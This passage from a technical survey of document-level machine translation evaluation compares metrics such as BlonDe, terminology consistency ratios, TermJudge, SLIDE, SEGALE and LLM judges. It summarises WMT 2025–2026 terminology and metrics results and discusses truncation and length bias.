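BlonDe = 2PR / (P + R)

As with BLEU, the program replaces a zero with a small number. The K categories include ordinary word n-grams and the four discourse categories. Without the n-grams, "Qiao scrunched her brows together" would get a perfect score against "Qiao lifted her heavy eyelids", since the name, the pronoun and the tense all match. For the passage about Qiao, BLEU scores the translation with "Joe" higher than the better one (41.5 to 35.9), while BlonDe scores it lower (17.4 to 59.8).

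To check the metric against people, Jiang and colleagues had professional translators and native English revisers rate the accuracy and fluency of seven translations of the novels. Raters saw either isolated sentences or whole documents, which they judged in blocks of five sentences. These are the correlations with their ratings:

| | Accuracy, sentences | Accuracy, documents | Fluency, sentences | Fluency, documents |
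| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlonDe | 0.350 | 0.417 | 0.314 | 0.358 |
| BLEU | 0.325 | 0.343 | 0.308 | 0.266 |

BlonDe clearly outperforms BLEU only when raters have the context, as its designers intended. Its correlation with the ratings is still modest, at 0.417, which accounts for about 17% of their variation, compared with 12% for BLEU. The study also compared BlonDe with ten other metrics, but not with COMET.

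BlonDe also does not check who a pronoun refers to. "He saw her" and "she saw him" both contain one masculine and one feminine pronoun, so reversing the two people changes only the n-gram part of the score. Like d-BLEU, BlonDe penalizes consistent choices that differ from the reference's, such as telling the whole story in the present tense.

Two older measures need no reference translation. They count how often a text repeats or links its content words, on the theory that a coherent text returns to the same things. When Jiang and colleagues tested them, both measures gave a professionally corrected translation a lower score than uncorrected machine output. Machine translation tends to repeat itself, and the measures cannot distinguish this from deliberate repetition.

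### Glossary matching and consistency ratios

Terminology seems easier to check than pronouns or tense, because the client often has a glossary that lists the required translations. A program can then count how often the output contains them. For documents, WMT's 2025 terminology task computed

accuracy = average over terms of min(1, t/s)

where s is the number of times a term occurs in the source and t the number of times one of its listed translations occurs in the output.

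Without a glossary, a program can still check whether the system translates a term the same way throughout by finding the words that translate each occurrence and computing a ratio. The definition of the ratio matters a lot when comparing, for example, two French translations of an English paper in which "machine translation" occurs six times. One uses the full term, "traduction automatique", the first time and shortens it to "traduction" after that. The other switches between the two.

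| Order of the six translations | Same as glossary | Same as first use | Same as most frequent | Same as previous use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| full, short, short, short, short, short | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| full, short, full, short, full, full | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 1/5 |

The translation in the first row follows an ordinary convention of scientific writing, yet on two of the four ratios it scores far below the translation that switches terms at random. In *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied three such ratios to four systems that translated English language-technology texts into French, and the systems ranked differently depending on the ratio.

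Dahan and colleagues mainly object that all these measures give their top score only to a text that never varies its terms. Trademarks, safety manuals and contracts may need that consistency. Scientific authors, however, write "machine translation", "MT", "automatic translation" or just "translation" for the same concept, and glossaries rarely list every form. In one example, the glossary contains "automatic translation system" but not the shorter "translation system", so a correct "système de traduction" gets no credit. Exact matching found only 62 to 63% of the term occurrences that their software could detect. Reducing words to their dictionary forms raised that to between 82 and 87%.

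Human translators varied their terms more than the four systems did, so a consistency ratio can penalize normal professional practice. Dahan and colleagues therefore also measure whether variation in the source survives translation, for instance whether an acronym stays an acronym in French. When they put glossary terms in the systems' prompts, accuracy and consistency rose but less of this variation survived. They could not tell from their counts whether the lost variation was worth keeping.

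### The terminology tasks of 2025 and 2026

Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, compared terminology in single sentences and in documents. The sentences came from SAP's software documentation, each with a dictionary of one or two terms, and the best systems used more than 97% of the terms correctly. The documents were chapters from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's annual reports, cut to about 2,000 English words, with a dictionary of up to 1,000 entries for the whole report. Only four teams entered the document track. These are averages over translation from English into Chinese and back:

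| System | Term accuracy | Consistency | chrF++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommandA-WMT | 83.6 | 91.5 | 59.6 |
| MeGuMa | 79.5 | 90.8 | 54.3 |
| Erlendur | 78.7 | 92.0 | 60.2 |
| STITCH | 72.8 | 87.4 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (organizers' baseline) | 54.7 | 81.9 | 47.9 |

Accuracy could also differ sharply by direction. MeGuMa reached 96.6% into Chinese and 62.4% into English.

Consistency here is the share of a term's occurrences that match the system's own most frequent translation of it. It varied much less than accuracy, and the baseline was fairly consistent although it missed nearly half of the required terms. Consistency was higher in the documents than in the sentences, possibly because a system that translates a whole document can copy its own earlier translations. Semenov and colleagues also measured consistency against the dictionary, but on the sentence track this ranked the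 systems almost the same way as term accuracy did (tau of 0.96), so it adds almost no information beyond accuracy.

Each system in the task also translated the texts with no dictionary, with the proper dictionary and, as a control, with a dictionary of random words and their translations in the reference. On the sentence track, the average chrF++ of the top-scoring system was 63.6 with no dictionary, 68.1 with random words and 71.0 with the proper terms. More than half of the gain therefore came from seeing some of the reference's wording, whether or not the words were terms. A developer would need this control to show that a higher chrF++ reflects better terminology.

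WMT (2026) replaced the sentence track with a harder document track, in which systems get no dictionary and have to work out the terms from sample sentences and their translations. The other track still supplies a dictionary, but it covers the whole collection, so most entries are irrelevant to any one document. The conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organizers' findings under the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

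The dictionary track results fit the second half of that subtitle. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) lists the eight best of the 22 submissions. These eight used the prescribed terms 93.4% to 95.7% of the time. The languages, subjects and scoring changed from 2025, so the two years are not directly comparable. The human reference scored 96.4% on average but only 93.6% for English to Polish, where five of the eight systems beat it. At that level, a higher score no longer indicates a better translation.

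Liao and Melero also show how glossary matching and quality estimation can conflict. The glossary gives one Polish term, "klapa bagażnika", for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a system that follows it must translate "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" as, in effect, "both the boot lid and the boot lid". A Polish editor would change one of them to a synonym, and CometKiwi scored that version 0.13 higher. Across the whole editing stage, edits that removed required terms consistently raised the CometKiwi score. Liao and Melero eventually accepted an edit only if it raised that score without lowering term accuracy.

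### Judging each departure: TermJudge

*TermJudge*, by three of the four researchers who argued for variation, uses an LLM to decide whether a departure from the expected term is an error. It needs the source, the translation and a glossary of the field, but no reference translation.

For each form of a term in the source, the program expects the glossary's translation or, if there is none, the one the translation system uses most often in the document. Because the most frequent translation may be wrong, an LLM checks it and replaces it if necessary. The program then compares every occurrence with the expected translation, ignoring inflection, and accepts matches without using the LLM again.

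Any other translation is a divergence, and the LLM (GPT-4.1 mini) answers up to two separate questions about it. The error judge checks whether the translation is valid in its context. If it is, the consistency judge checks how the document translates the concept elsewhere and decides whether the change is justified, for example because it is a first mention or avoids repetition. Terms that occur only once always go to the error judge, because their expected form could come from the translation being tested.

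These verdicts come from one system's English–French translation of conference talks:

| Source term | Expected | System wrote | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| annotation | annotation | annotation humaine | Justified: first mention, adds a clarification |
| dataset | ensemble de données | jeu de données | Unjustified: switches synonyms for no reason |
| word embedding | plongement lexical | incorporation de mots | Error: invented literal translation |
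| retrieval | recherche | récupération | Error: everyday word instead of the term |

Matches and justified variations carry no penalty. Errors carry a penalty of 1 to 4 points, with 3 for an invented literal translation or an everyday word and 4 for a term left in English. The score is the average penalty over all occurrences, so a document with 100 terms, four of them invented and two left in English, scores (4 × 3 + 2 × 4)/100 = 0.20. The weights are debatable. For example, a term that the system drops gets only 1 point because the designers gave each broad group of errors the penalty of its mildest member.

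For validation, the researchers used bio-MQM, a set of biomedical texts with expert error marks. They took 50 English documents, each with eight machine translations and two human translations into French, and counted the marked errors that overlapped a term. The table gives Soft Pairwise Accuracy (SPA) for whole systems and pairwise accuracy for the ten translations of one segment or one document:

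| Metric | Systems (SPA) | Segments | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TermJudge | 0.844 | 0.606 | 0.557 |
| QE on the divergent terms only | 0.769–0.803 | 0.593–0.599 | 0.516–0.543 |
| QE on every sentence | 0.729–0.736 | 0.583–0.591 | 0.533–0.566 |
| Counting glossary matches | 0.723–0.730 | 0.595–0.598 | 0.445–0.449 |

The ranges cover three QE models (CometKiwi, MetricX-24 and GEMBA-MQM) and two ways of counting matches. Chance would give an SPA of about 0.59. Much of the improvement over ordinary QE comes from scoring only the places where a term diverges, even without a special judge. When CometKiwi and GEMBA-MQM score those same places, TermJudge's lead over them in SPA is not statistically significant. When terms that occur only once are excluded, its lead in SPA is not significant over any metric.

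The results for individual documents are much weaker. Given two translations of the same document, TermJudge scored the one with better terms higher 55.7% of the time, compared with 56.6% for MetricX-24, which does not specifically assess terminology. A document has only about 26 term occurrences, so a single error can change which translation ranks higher. TermJudge is therefore more useful for comparing systems over a whole test set than for deciding which translation of one report to publish.

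The bio-MQM test is also weak evidence about consistency, since it measures term errors of every kind. A set of geoscience articles with 3,373 labeled term occurrences provides a more direct test. On these articles, the LLM's verdicts separated errors from acceptable terms reasonably well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.728 (0.5 would be chance). But the consistency judge flagged only four of the 101 occurrences that annotators had marked solely as inconsistent with the rest of the document. Of the 149 occurrences it did flag, the annotators had left 104 unmarked. Some disagreement is expected, because the annotators recorded any variation between correct translations, whereas the judge flags only variation without a reason. Still, nobody has yet shown that the judge can tell careless variation from deliberate variation as a person would.

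The researchers also revisited whether a glossary in the prompt does more harm than good. On research papers, the glossary raised the share of terms in the expected form from 72.2% to 78.5%. Errors fell by 3.6 percentage points, justified variation by 2.4 and unjustified variation by 0.3. On the conference talks, errors fell by 9.9 points and justified variation by 1.7. By the judge's verdicts, the glossary removed more errors than justified variation, but nearly all the variation it removed was justified. CometKiwi, applied to every sentence, scored the translations made without the glossary higher in 11 of 16 comparisons on the talks.

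### Asking an LLM to rate coherence directly

An LLM judge can read a whole document and rate its coherence directly, without any counting, but it needs the source to do this. A translation that calls Qiao "Joe" throughout is coherent, and a judge that sees only the English cannot tell that the name is wrong. A faithful translation of a rambling speech should also ramble, so a judge needs the source to tell whether the rambling is an error. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 rate fluency without the source, and their counts of cohesion errors came from a comparison with the reference. For their only human check, they asked people whether they agreed with the verdicts after showing them the verdicts.

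Semenov and colleagues gave their judges more to work with. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each received the full source and translation of the finance documents, together with the term list, and marked the errors in three sentences at a time. The weights are the same as in GEMBA-MQM, except that a critical error costs 10 points instead of 25. Lower totals are better:

| System | GPT-4o, no dictionary | GPT-4o, proper dictionary | GPT-5, no dictionary | GPT-5, proper dictionary |
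| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erlendur | 74.0 | 75.7 | 33.1 | 29.2 |
| CommandA-WMT | 84.8 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 37.7 |
| STITCH | 104.9 | 174.4 | 90.4 | 57.2 |
| MeGuMa | 133.1 | 166.8 | 116.0 | 85.1 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both ranked Erlendur and CommandA-WMT as the best two systems, but they disagreed about whether the dictionary helped. GPT-5 rated all four systems better with it, while GPT-4o rated three of them worse, STITCH by two thirds. Semenov and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes reported a terminology error where the output matched the dictionary exactly, so they rely more on GPT-5. They had no human ratings to check either judge against, and knew of no study that had compared automatic terminology scores with human judgments.

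An LLM's own category labels are also a poor guide. In the bio-MQM test, GEMBA-MQM had an SPA of 0.736 when all the errors it marked were counted and 0.689 when only those it labeled as terminology were counted. The experts themselves had labeled only about a fifth of the errors that affected terms as terminology.

Researchers nevertheless report LLM scores as evidence that a system handles context better. In *LOONG*, Wang and colleagues compared their system with a 7-billion-parameter model that translated news commentary into English one sentence at a time. The LLM judge's score rose from 78.4 to 90.7, while COMET rose from 86.7 to 88.0. The judge may have detected improvements in coherence that COMET cannot. Its scores may also be more spread out, since COMET scores for competent systems are usually close together. Telling these explanations apart would require ratings from people who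 read the whole articles.

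## Do quality estimation models stay accurate on long texts?

A metric can detect that a character's name changes between chapter 1 and chapter 9 only if both chapters fit into its input. Most trained metrics accept no more than a page or two. According to *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, COMET accepts 512 tokens, or about 360 English words, for each of the source, the output and the reference. MetricX accepts 1,536 tokens for all its inputs together, so without a reference it has room for about 540 words of source and as many of translation. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the QE version of MetricX-24 only 512 tokens, so the limit may depend on how researchers set up the model.

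When a text exceeds the limit, the software keeps the beginning and discards the rest. The second half of a chapter can then be gibberish without any effect on the score. The cut can also fall in different places in the two texts. If a German translation takes 20% more tokens than its English source, its first 512 tokens cover only the first 427 tokens of the English. The other 85 English tokens that the software keeps then appear to have no translation.

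Raunak, Post and Kocmi (2023), in *SLIDE*, measured how soon this happens with ordinary test data. They joined consecutive sentences from WMT's 2022 test and counted the passages that exceeded 512 tokens, the limit of the encoder they used:

| Sentences joined | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 19.5% |
| 8 | 24.3% | 24.2% | 43.3% |
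| 10 | 38.3% | 38.3% | 64.1% |

MetricX-25 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, and many LLM judges accept at least as many. A longer input limit prevents truncation, but a model can process a whole text and still score it inaccurately.

### Missing and invented sentences

*Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* tested whether MetricX-24 detects missing text when the input is within the length limit. The test used documents from WMT's 2024 metrics data in three language pairs, with each document's sentences joined together, and excluded any document whose source and translation totaled more than 1,024 tokens. Deleting one or two sentences from the translation simulated an omission. Deleting one or two sentences from the source and the reference simulated an addition, because the translation then contained text that matched nothing in either. The paper compared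 the metric's scores with human scores using Kendall's tau, and both MetricX-24 and its QE version showed little sensitivity to the changes.

This seems to contradict Juraska and colleagues' result that MetricX-24 scored an intact translation above one with a part missing 96.3% of the time. But their test only compared two versions of the same translation. Suppose the intact version of a ten-sentence passage has a penalty of 2.0 and the version without one sentence has 2.3. The metric passes the test, but it still ranks the incomplete version above another system's complete translation that has a penalty of 2.5 for clumsy phrasing. Also, most of the artificial examples used to train MetricX were single sentences, in which a missing part makes up more of the text.

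A program can also look for omissions directly, as Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) do with ordinary translation models. Suppose "she left the house at dawn" is translated into German as "Sie verließ das Haus" ("she left the house"). Given the German, a German-to-English model should assign a higher probability to the shorter English sentence than to the full source, which suggests that the output omits "at dawn". The same comparison in the other direction finds words in the output that have no source. The method was about as accurate as a detector that needed a specially trained QE model, but it compares single sentences, so a program must first match each source sentence with its translation.

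Omissions and additions may not be equally easy to detect. chrF, for instance, deducts far more for missing words than for invented ones. Machine Translate's program for WMT in October 2026 lists QEbreak, Maksim Silchenko's audit of this asymmetry. Silchenko registered the design in advance, which keeps results from influencing the choice of tests.

### Scoring a sentence with its neighbors

A QE model that scores one sentence at a time cannot check a pronoun that depends on an earlier sentence. In an example from Raunak and colleagues, "Where is it?" follows "I need my hat", so the German for "it" has to be "er".

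Vernikos and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in 2022. Their program puts the preceding sentences in front of the one to be scored and runs the encoder on all of them, so that the vector for "er" can reflect the hat. It then passes only the current sentence's vectors to COMET's scoring network. The metric still scores one sentence at a time, much as it was trained to.

The method did not clearly improve system rankings. In Raunak and colleagues' comparison on WMT's 2022 data, its reference-based version ordered 83.6% of system pairs as the MQM raters did, the same share as COMET's 2020 version. Its QE version ordered 73.7% correctly, compared with 77.0% for CometKiwi without any context, although the QE version is probably built on an older model.

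Raunak and colleagues propose SLIDE, which moves a window of w sentences through a document, s sentences at a time. With w = 4 and s = 2, a ten-sentence document yields windows of sentences 1–4, 3–6, 5–8 and 7–10. CometKiwi gives each window a single score, as if it were one long sentence, and SLIDE averages the scores over the test set. SLIDE ignores leftover sentences that don't fill a window, so with w = 6 and s = 6 it scores only the first six sentences of an eleven-sentence document.

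The table shows the share of system pairs that each metric put in the same order as human raters:

| Metric | MQM ratings (274 pairs) | Plain scores (564 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best version of MetricX (with a reference) | 0.865 | 0.850 |
| SLIDE, w = 6, s = 6 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| COMET-22 (with a reference) | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| SLIDE, w = 7, s = 1 | 0.839 | 0.814 |
| SLIDE, w = 2, s = 1 | 0.807 | 0.825 |
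| CometKiwi, sentence by sentence | 0.770 | 0.816 |
| chrF | 0.734 | 0.758 |
| BLEU | 0.708 | 0.704 |

On the MQM ratings, windows of six sentences raised the number of correctly ordered pairs from about 211 to 231, one more than COMET-22 got with a reference. The same windows did not improve COMET-22. Raunak and colleagues conclude that the surrounding source text may supply the same information as a reference, which would explain why a metric that already has a reference gains nothing from context. The windows also did not help the 2020 QE version of COMET, which encodes the source and the translation separately.

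The comparison somewhat overstates SLIDE's accuracy, because Raunak and colleagues tried 55 combinations of w and s, and w = 6 and s = 6 was the best on the same data they used to report its accuracy. On the plain scores, windows of seven sentences did no better than single sentences. Accuracy also began to fall when the windows got too long, perhaps partly because of truncation.

The systems in this test had translated each sentence separately, so sentence 5 of the output always corresponded to sentence 5 of the source. SLIDE relies on this correspondence, so a system that merges or splits sentences would misalign SLIDE's windows, just as it misaligns BLEU's segments.

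### Training on longer passages

A metric trained on sentences may need training on paragraphs to score them accurately. Deutsch, Juraska and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* by building paragraphs from existing sentence ratings. WMT's raters score consecutive sentences with the document in view, so the researchers combined as many as ten sentences rated by the same person into each paragraph. They added up the sentences' MQM penalties and averaged plain scores.

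They then trained a reference-based model of the MetricX type on passages of one to ten sentences, and an otherwise identical model on single sentences only. The two models agreed with human ratings equally well on paragraphs of every length. Scoring a whole paragraph at once also gave nearly the same result as averaging the scores of its sentences, with a correlation of at least 0.85. Agreement with the raters on individual paragraphs improved as the paragraphs got longer, presumably because random errors in the scores canceled out.

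Deutsch and colleagues suspect that judging a translation is mostly a local task, because the matching phrase in the reference is usually enough to tell whether the output is right. They had to invent an example where it isn't, with the source text "Maria said no. She did not slap the green witch." Spanish can leave out the pronoun, and the reference does so ("No le dió una bofetada a la bruja verde"). If the output begins with "Él" (he), only the sentence about Maria shows that this is a mistake.

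Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to QE on long documents. It tested context with metrics that use a reference, where context matters least because the reference already resolves most of the same ambiguity. The systems had also translated sentence by sentence, so no output contained merged, reordered or missing sentences. Deutsch and colleagues expect metrics trained on sentences to do worse on such output. Their results are therefore compatible with later tests that found MetricX-24 insensitive to missing sentences.

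Haq, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context Reference-based MT Quality Estimation*, reported a much larger benefit from longer training examples. They joined neighboring segments and gave each joined passage a score weighted by length:

score = (C₁ × s₁ + C₂ × s₂) / (C₁ + C₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the human scores of the two segments, and C₁ and C₂ are their lengths in characters, counting both source and translation. For example, joining a 100-character segment scored 90 with a 300-character segment scored 50 gives a combined score of 60. Averaged over four language pairs, the correlation with human scores was 0.412 for COMET-22 and 0.744 for the best model trained on joined segments.

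Context probably explains little of this gain. Memory limits kept Haq and colleagues to joining two segments at a time, but the correlation on the English–Russian MQM ratings still rose from 0.075 to 0.874. Unlike COMET-22, the new models were trained on the same mixture of rating scales as the test set. Haq and colleagues also drew the test passages at random from the same collection as the training data. They did not report a model trained on the same ratings without joining segments, which would have shown how much the extra length contributed. These models also use a reference translation.

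### Segment, align, score

*Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* proposes SEGALE, a method that prepares the text for the metric without changing the metric itself. First, a program splits the source and the translation into sentences.

Next, an aligner matches the sentences of the two texts. It converts each sentence, and each run of neighboring sentences, into a vector. It then pairs up the texts from beginning to end so that the total penalty is as low as possible. A pair's penalty is lower when its vectors are more alike. A pair can contain up to 16 sentences in total, so one long German sentence can match three short English ones. The aligner can also leave a sentence unmatched, which adds a penalty called the skip cost.

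The skip cost determines what the aligner treats as an omission. If it is too high, the aligner pairs unrelated sentences rather than skip them, and if it is too low, the aligner leaves translated sentences unmatched. SEGALE starts with a high skip cost and lowers it in small steps until the average alignment cost of the pairs becomes suspiciously low or the share of unmatched sentences gets too large, then goes back one step. The researchers also trained their own vector model on about 130,000 artificial examples to distinguish the translation of two sentences from a version with one sentence missing.

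Finally, the metric scores every matched pair, each unmatched piece gets the worst possible score (0 for COMET, 25 for MetricX), and the document's score is the average. For example, a ten-sentence translation with a MetricX penalty of 2 for each sentence averages 2.0. If one sentence is missing, the average rises to (9 × 2 + 25)/10 = 4.3. SEGALE also reports the share of unmatched pieces, so a reader can tell missing or invented text from poor translation.

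To test the method, the researchers removed the sentence boundaries from translations in WMT's 2024 data and had SEGALE find them again. They ran it on the original translations and on three altered sets. In one, they had removed 10% of the segments from the translations. In another, they had removed 10% from the source and the reference, so that the translations contained extra text. In the last, GPT-4o had merged some neighboring source segments. They compared SEGALE with the true alignment and with mwerSegmenter, a 2005 program that cuts up the output so as to minimize its word differences from a reference. The table gives Kendall's tau between human scores and the QE version of MetricX-24 for documents:

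| Test set | True alignment | SEGALE | mwerSegmenter | Unmatched text, true / SEGALE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.268 | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0% / 0.7% |
| Text missing | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.144 | 10% / 5.8% |
| Text added | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.273 | 10% / 11.2% |
| Source segments merged | 0.267 | 0.260 | 0.213 | 0% / 1.2% |

SEGALE did about as well as the true alignment on all four sets. When text was missing, mwerSegmenter's tau was about half that of SEGALE and the true alignment. mwerSegmenter has to match every reference sentence with some of the output, so when a translation is missing, it takes pieces from well-translated neighboring sentences. It also needs a reference, whereas SEGALE aligns the output with the source directly.

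The result for missing text is less impressive than it looks. SEGALE marked only 5.8% of the text as unmatched when the researchers had removed 10%. No human rated the altered translations. The researchers instead gave each removed segment a human score of 25, the same penalty SEGALE gives unmatched text, so the two scores were bound to agree wherever the aligner found the gap. This may be why tau was slightly higher for the altered translations than for the intact ones. All the taus are also low. A tau of 0.285 means the metric ordered about 64% of the pairs correctly, compared with 57% for mwerSegmenter's 0.144.

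The researchers then used SEGALE to evaluate seven open models on a whole Chinese web novel, which the models translated into English in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Most of the models got sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the share of unmatched text rose. EuroLLM, for example, summarized the 4,000-token passages in English instead of translating them. Only Qwen2.5-72B stayed fairly stable, and it even improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens. The test used a single book, and newer models can handle longer passages, but it shows why it helps to report unmatched text separately, because a fluent summary could score quite well on a metric insensitive to missing sentences.

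### LLM judges overlook errors in long documents

LLM judges can read a chapter without any alignment. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, tested whether these judges still find the errors in longer texts. Using a version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku the same translations from WMT's 2024 data in segments (103 tokens on average, counting source and translation), in whole documents (507 tokens) and in groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). An ideal judge would mark the same errors at every length.

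All three models marked far fewer errors in longer input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists totaled about 1,000 tokens per document when it evaluated segment by segment, but only about 300 when it evaluated the whole document at once. Domhan and Zhu point out that 99% of chatbot replies in a large public collection are shorter than 516 tokens, so the models may have had little practice writing such long lists. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also became worse at ranking translation systems as the input grew longer.

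Five worked examples of about the same length as the test passages hardly helped. The best method without further training gave the judge the full source and translation but asked for the errors in one sentence of the translation at a time. This needs no alignment, because the model finds the matching source text itself. The number of marked errors stayed much more stable, and in long documents they overlapped more with the errors human experts had marked. On single segments, GPT-4o with this prompt ordered 86.5% of system pairs correctly, close to the 86.9% of the best metric in the 2024 task.

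The judge has to process the document once for every sentence. A chapter of 5,000 tokens, counting source and translation, might have 100 translated sentences, so scoring it would take 500,000 tokens of input. Providers charge less for the repeated text.

A judge that works through the translation sentence by sentence also misses sentences that were left out. Domhan and Zhu acknowledge that their prompt cannot penalize such omissions. The judge that Tan and colleagues used for literary texts works sentence by sentence, so it needs a second measure, such as d-BLEU, beside it.

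Domhan and Zhu therefore recommend fine-tuning where possible. They trained GPT-4o on 43,307 rated examples of all three lengths, which made its error counts and rankings stable. The fine-tuned model marked fewer errors in short texts than the other methods did but still ranked systems well, so a judge does not need a long list of errors to rank systems correctly, although an editor needs one to fix them.

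The longest inputs in the study were random groups of short documents, not continuous texts. The results show that judges miss more errors as the input gets longer, but they cannot show how well a judge follows a story.

### Longer passages, lower scores

Zhang and colleagues found that scores also fall when a text gets longer without getting worse. They took professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages, treated them as free of errors, and scored the first segment (one or two sentences) of each document, then the first two segments, and so on up to five. The first column of figures in the table shows how much each metric's score fell between one segment and five, on a scale of 0 to 100, across the ten languages.

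In a second experiment, a language model rephrased existing translations to produce a shorter and a longer version of each passage. Zhang and colleagues kept the 1,759 pairs in which both professional raters judged the two versions equally good. An unbiased metric should score the shorter version higher about half the time.

| Metric | Points lost from one to five segments | Shorter version preferred, from English | Shorter version preferred, into English |
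| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B as judge | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 as judge (Pro in the first test, Flash in the second) | 1.8–8.6 | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With 800 to 900 pairs per direction, chance alone would move these percentages by about 1.7 points. That is too little to explain MetricX-24's preference for shorter translations from English, CometKiwi's preference for shorter translations into English, or Gemini's preference for longer ones. The other results are close to 50%.

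The falling scores are harder to interpret because they prove a bias only if the translations contain no errors. On this scale a minor error costs 4 points, so a loss of 4 to 8 points corresponds to one or two minor errors in the four added segments. Professional translators could easily make that many, or at least strict raters could find them. Zhang and colleagues expect some decline for this reason but consider the actual losses too large, especially in the LLM judges' scores.

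The judges' falling scores are consistent with Domhan and Zhu's finding that judges mark fewer errors in longer input. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one minor error in each of five segments when it scores them separately. Given all five together, it might mark only three, but the total penalty would still be three times that of the first segment alone.

Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX-24's falling scores to its training data, in which few long passages are free of errors. The model seems to have learned that length itself predicts errors. Making the model larger did not reduce its preference for shorter translations. They then trained a version to predict error density, the penalty divided by the length. A 100-token passage with a penalty of 2 and a 500-token passage with a penalty of 10 both have a density of 0.02, so length no longer helps the model predict the answer. Multiplying the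 predicted density by the length then gives a normal score. Training on density reduced the decline for passages of more than three segments, while agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original model's. Some decline remained because even a tiny false density produces a larger penalty in a longer text.

If a publisher sends every paragraph that scores below a fixed threshold to an editor, the editor would get too many long paragraphs because of this bias. The bias matters less for comparing systems on the same passages, because the source text is equally long for all of them. But a wordier system would still score a little lower with MetricX-24 and higher with Gemini.

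Length also affects methods that cut a text into aligned pieces. If ten sentences each have a MetricX penalty of 2, the average is 2. If a system merges two of them, the merged piece has a penalty of about 4, and the average over nine pieces rises to 2.2 although the translation is no worse. The effect seems to be small, since SEGALE's agreement with human scores hardly changed when GPT-4o merged source segments.

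### What an average over pieces leaves out

SEGALE aligns both texts in order, so it would heavily penalize the shuffled document that scored 92.5 on d-BLEU. But it also penalizes deliberate reordering. Suppose a translator moves the third of ten sentences to a later point where it reads better. The aligner can no longer pair it with its source, so the source sentence and its translation each receive the penalty of 25 for unmatched sentences. If the other nine pairs each receive a penalty of 2, the average is (9 × 2 + 2 × 25)/11 = 6.2, compared with 4.3 if the translator had left the sentence out. The SEGALE tests did not include any reordered text.

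An average also does not show where the errors are. A novel with 100 pieces that each have a penalty of 2 gets the same score as one with 95 nearly perfect pieces that have a penalty of 1 and five very bad ones that have a penalty of 21. If those five make up the last chapter, most readers would much prefer the first version. Publishing the worst scores along with the average would show the difference.

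Inconsistency is harder to recover because it does not show up in the individual scores. Li and colleagues describe a book on glacial history whose Chinese text has different words for an ice age and for the colder periods within it, the glacials. Qwen3.8 Flash confused the two when translating the book in chunks, even with a glossary drawn from the full source. In other books, their own model kept recurring names the same when it translated the whole text at once but changed them when it worked in chunks. They chose these examples to support translating whole documents, so they do not show how common the problem is.

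If half the chapters spell a name one acceptable way and half spell it another, a metric that scores aligned pieces will score every piece as correct, and the average will equal that of a consistent translation. A judge that receives the whole document with each sentence, as in Domhan and Zhu's method, has the information to mark the second spelling as an error, but they did not test whether it does.

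## Does a reference still improve agreement with human judges?

The WMT tests of 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence on whether a reference still helps, because they compare reference-based and reference-free metrics against the same human ratings. WMT's segments were single sentences through 2024 and have been longer passages since, so the recent results apply to paragraphs but not necessarily to whole chapters.

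Both tests treat the human scores as correct, although researchers have doubts about them. In 2025, raters used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. In 2026, they used contrastive ESA.

### Measuring agreement on differences

For whole systems, WMT has kept SPA, which compares the statistical confidence that one system beats another under human scores and under metric scores. For segments, the 2026 test replaced tie-adjusted pairwise accuracy with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which DiIanni and Deutsch proposed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025). Unlike pairwise accuracy, PDP accounts for how much better one translation scored than the other, as well as which one scored higher.

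For every two translations of the same segment, let dₕ be the difference between their human scores and dₘ the difference between their metric scores. PDP is the Pearson correlation between dₕ and dₘ over all such pairs in the test set. DiIanni and Deutsch enter each pair in both orders, A minus B and B minus A, so the differences average zero and the formula becomes

PDP = Σ dₕdₘ / √(Σ dₕ² × Σ dₘ²)

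Here is an invented example with three systems and two segments:

| | Humans | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segment 1, system A | 90 | 85 |
| Segment 1, system B | 80 | 88 |
| Segment 1, system C | 40 | 60 |
| Segment 2, system A | 95 | 80 |
| Segment 2, system B | 95 | 70 |
| Segment 2, system C | 90 | 75 |

The metric agrees with the humans on only three of the six pairs, but PDP is 2,340/√(4,250 × 1,568) = 0.91. PDP is high because System C's translation of segment 1 is much worse than the other two, and the metric gets those large differences right. Without that translation, PDP would be −0.19.

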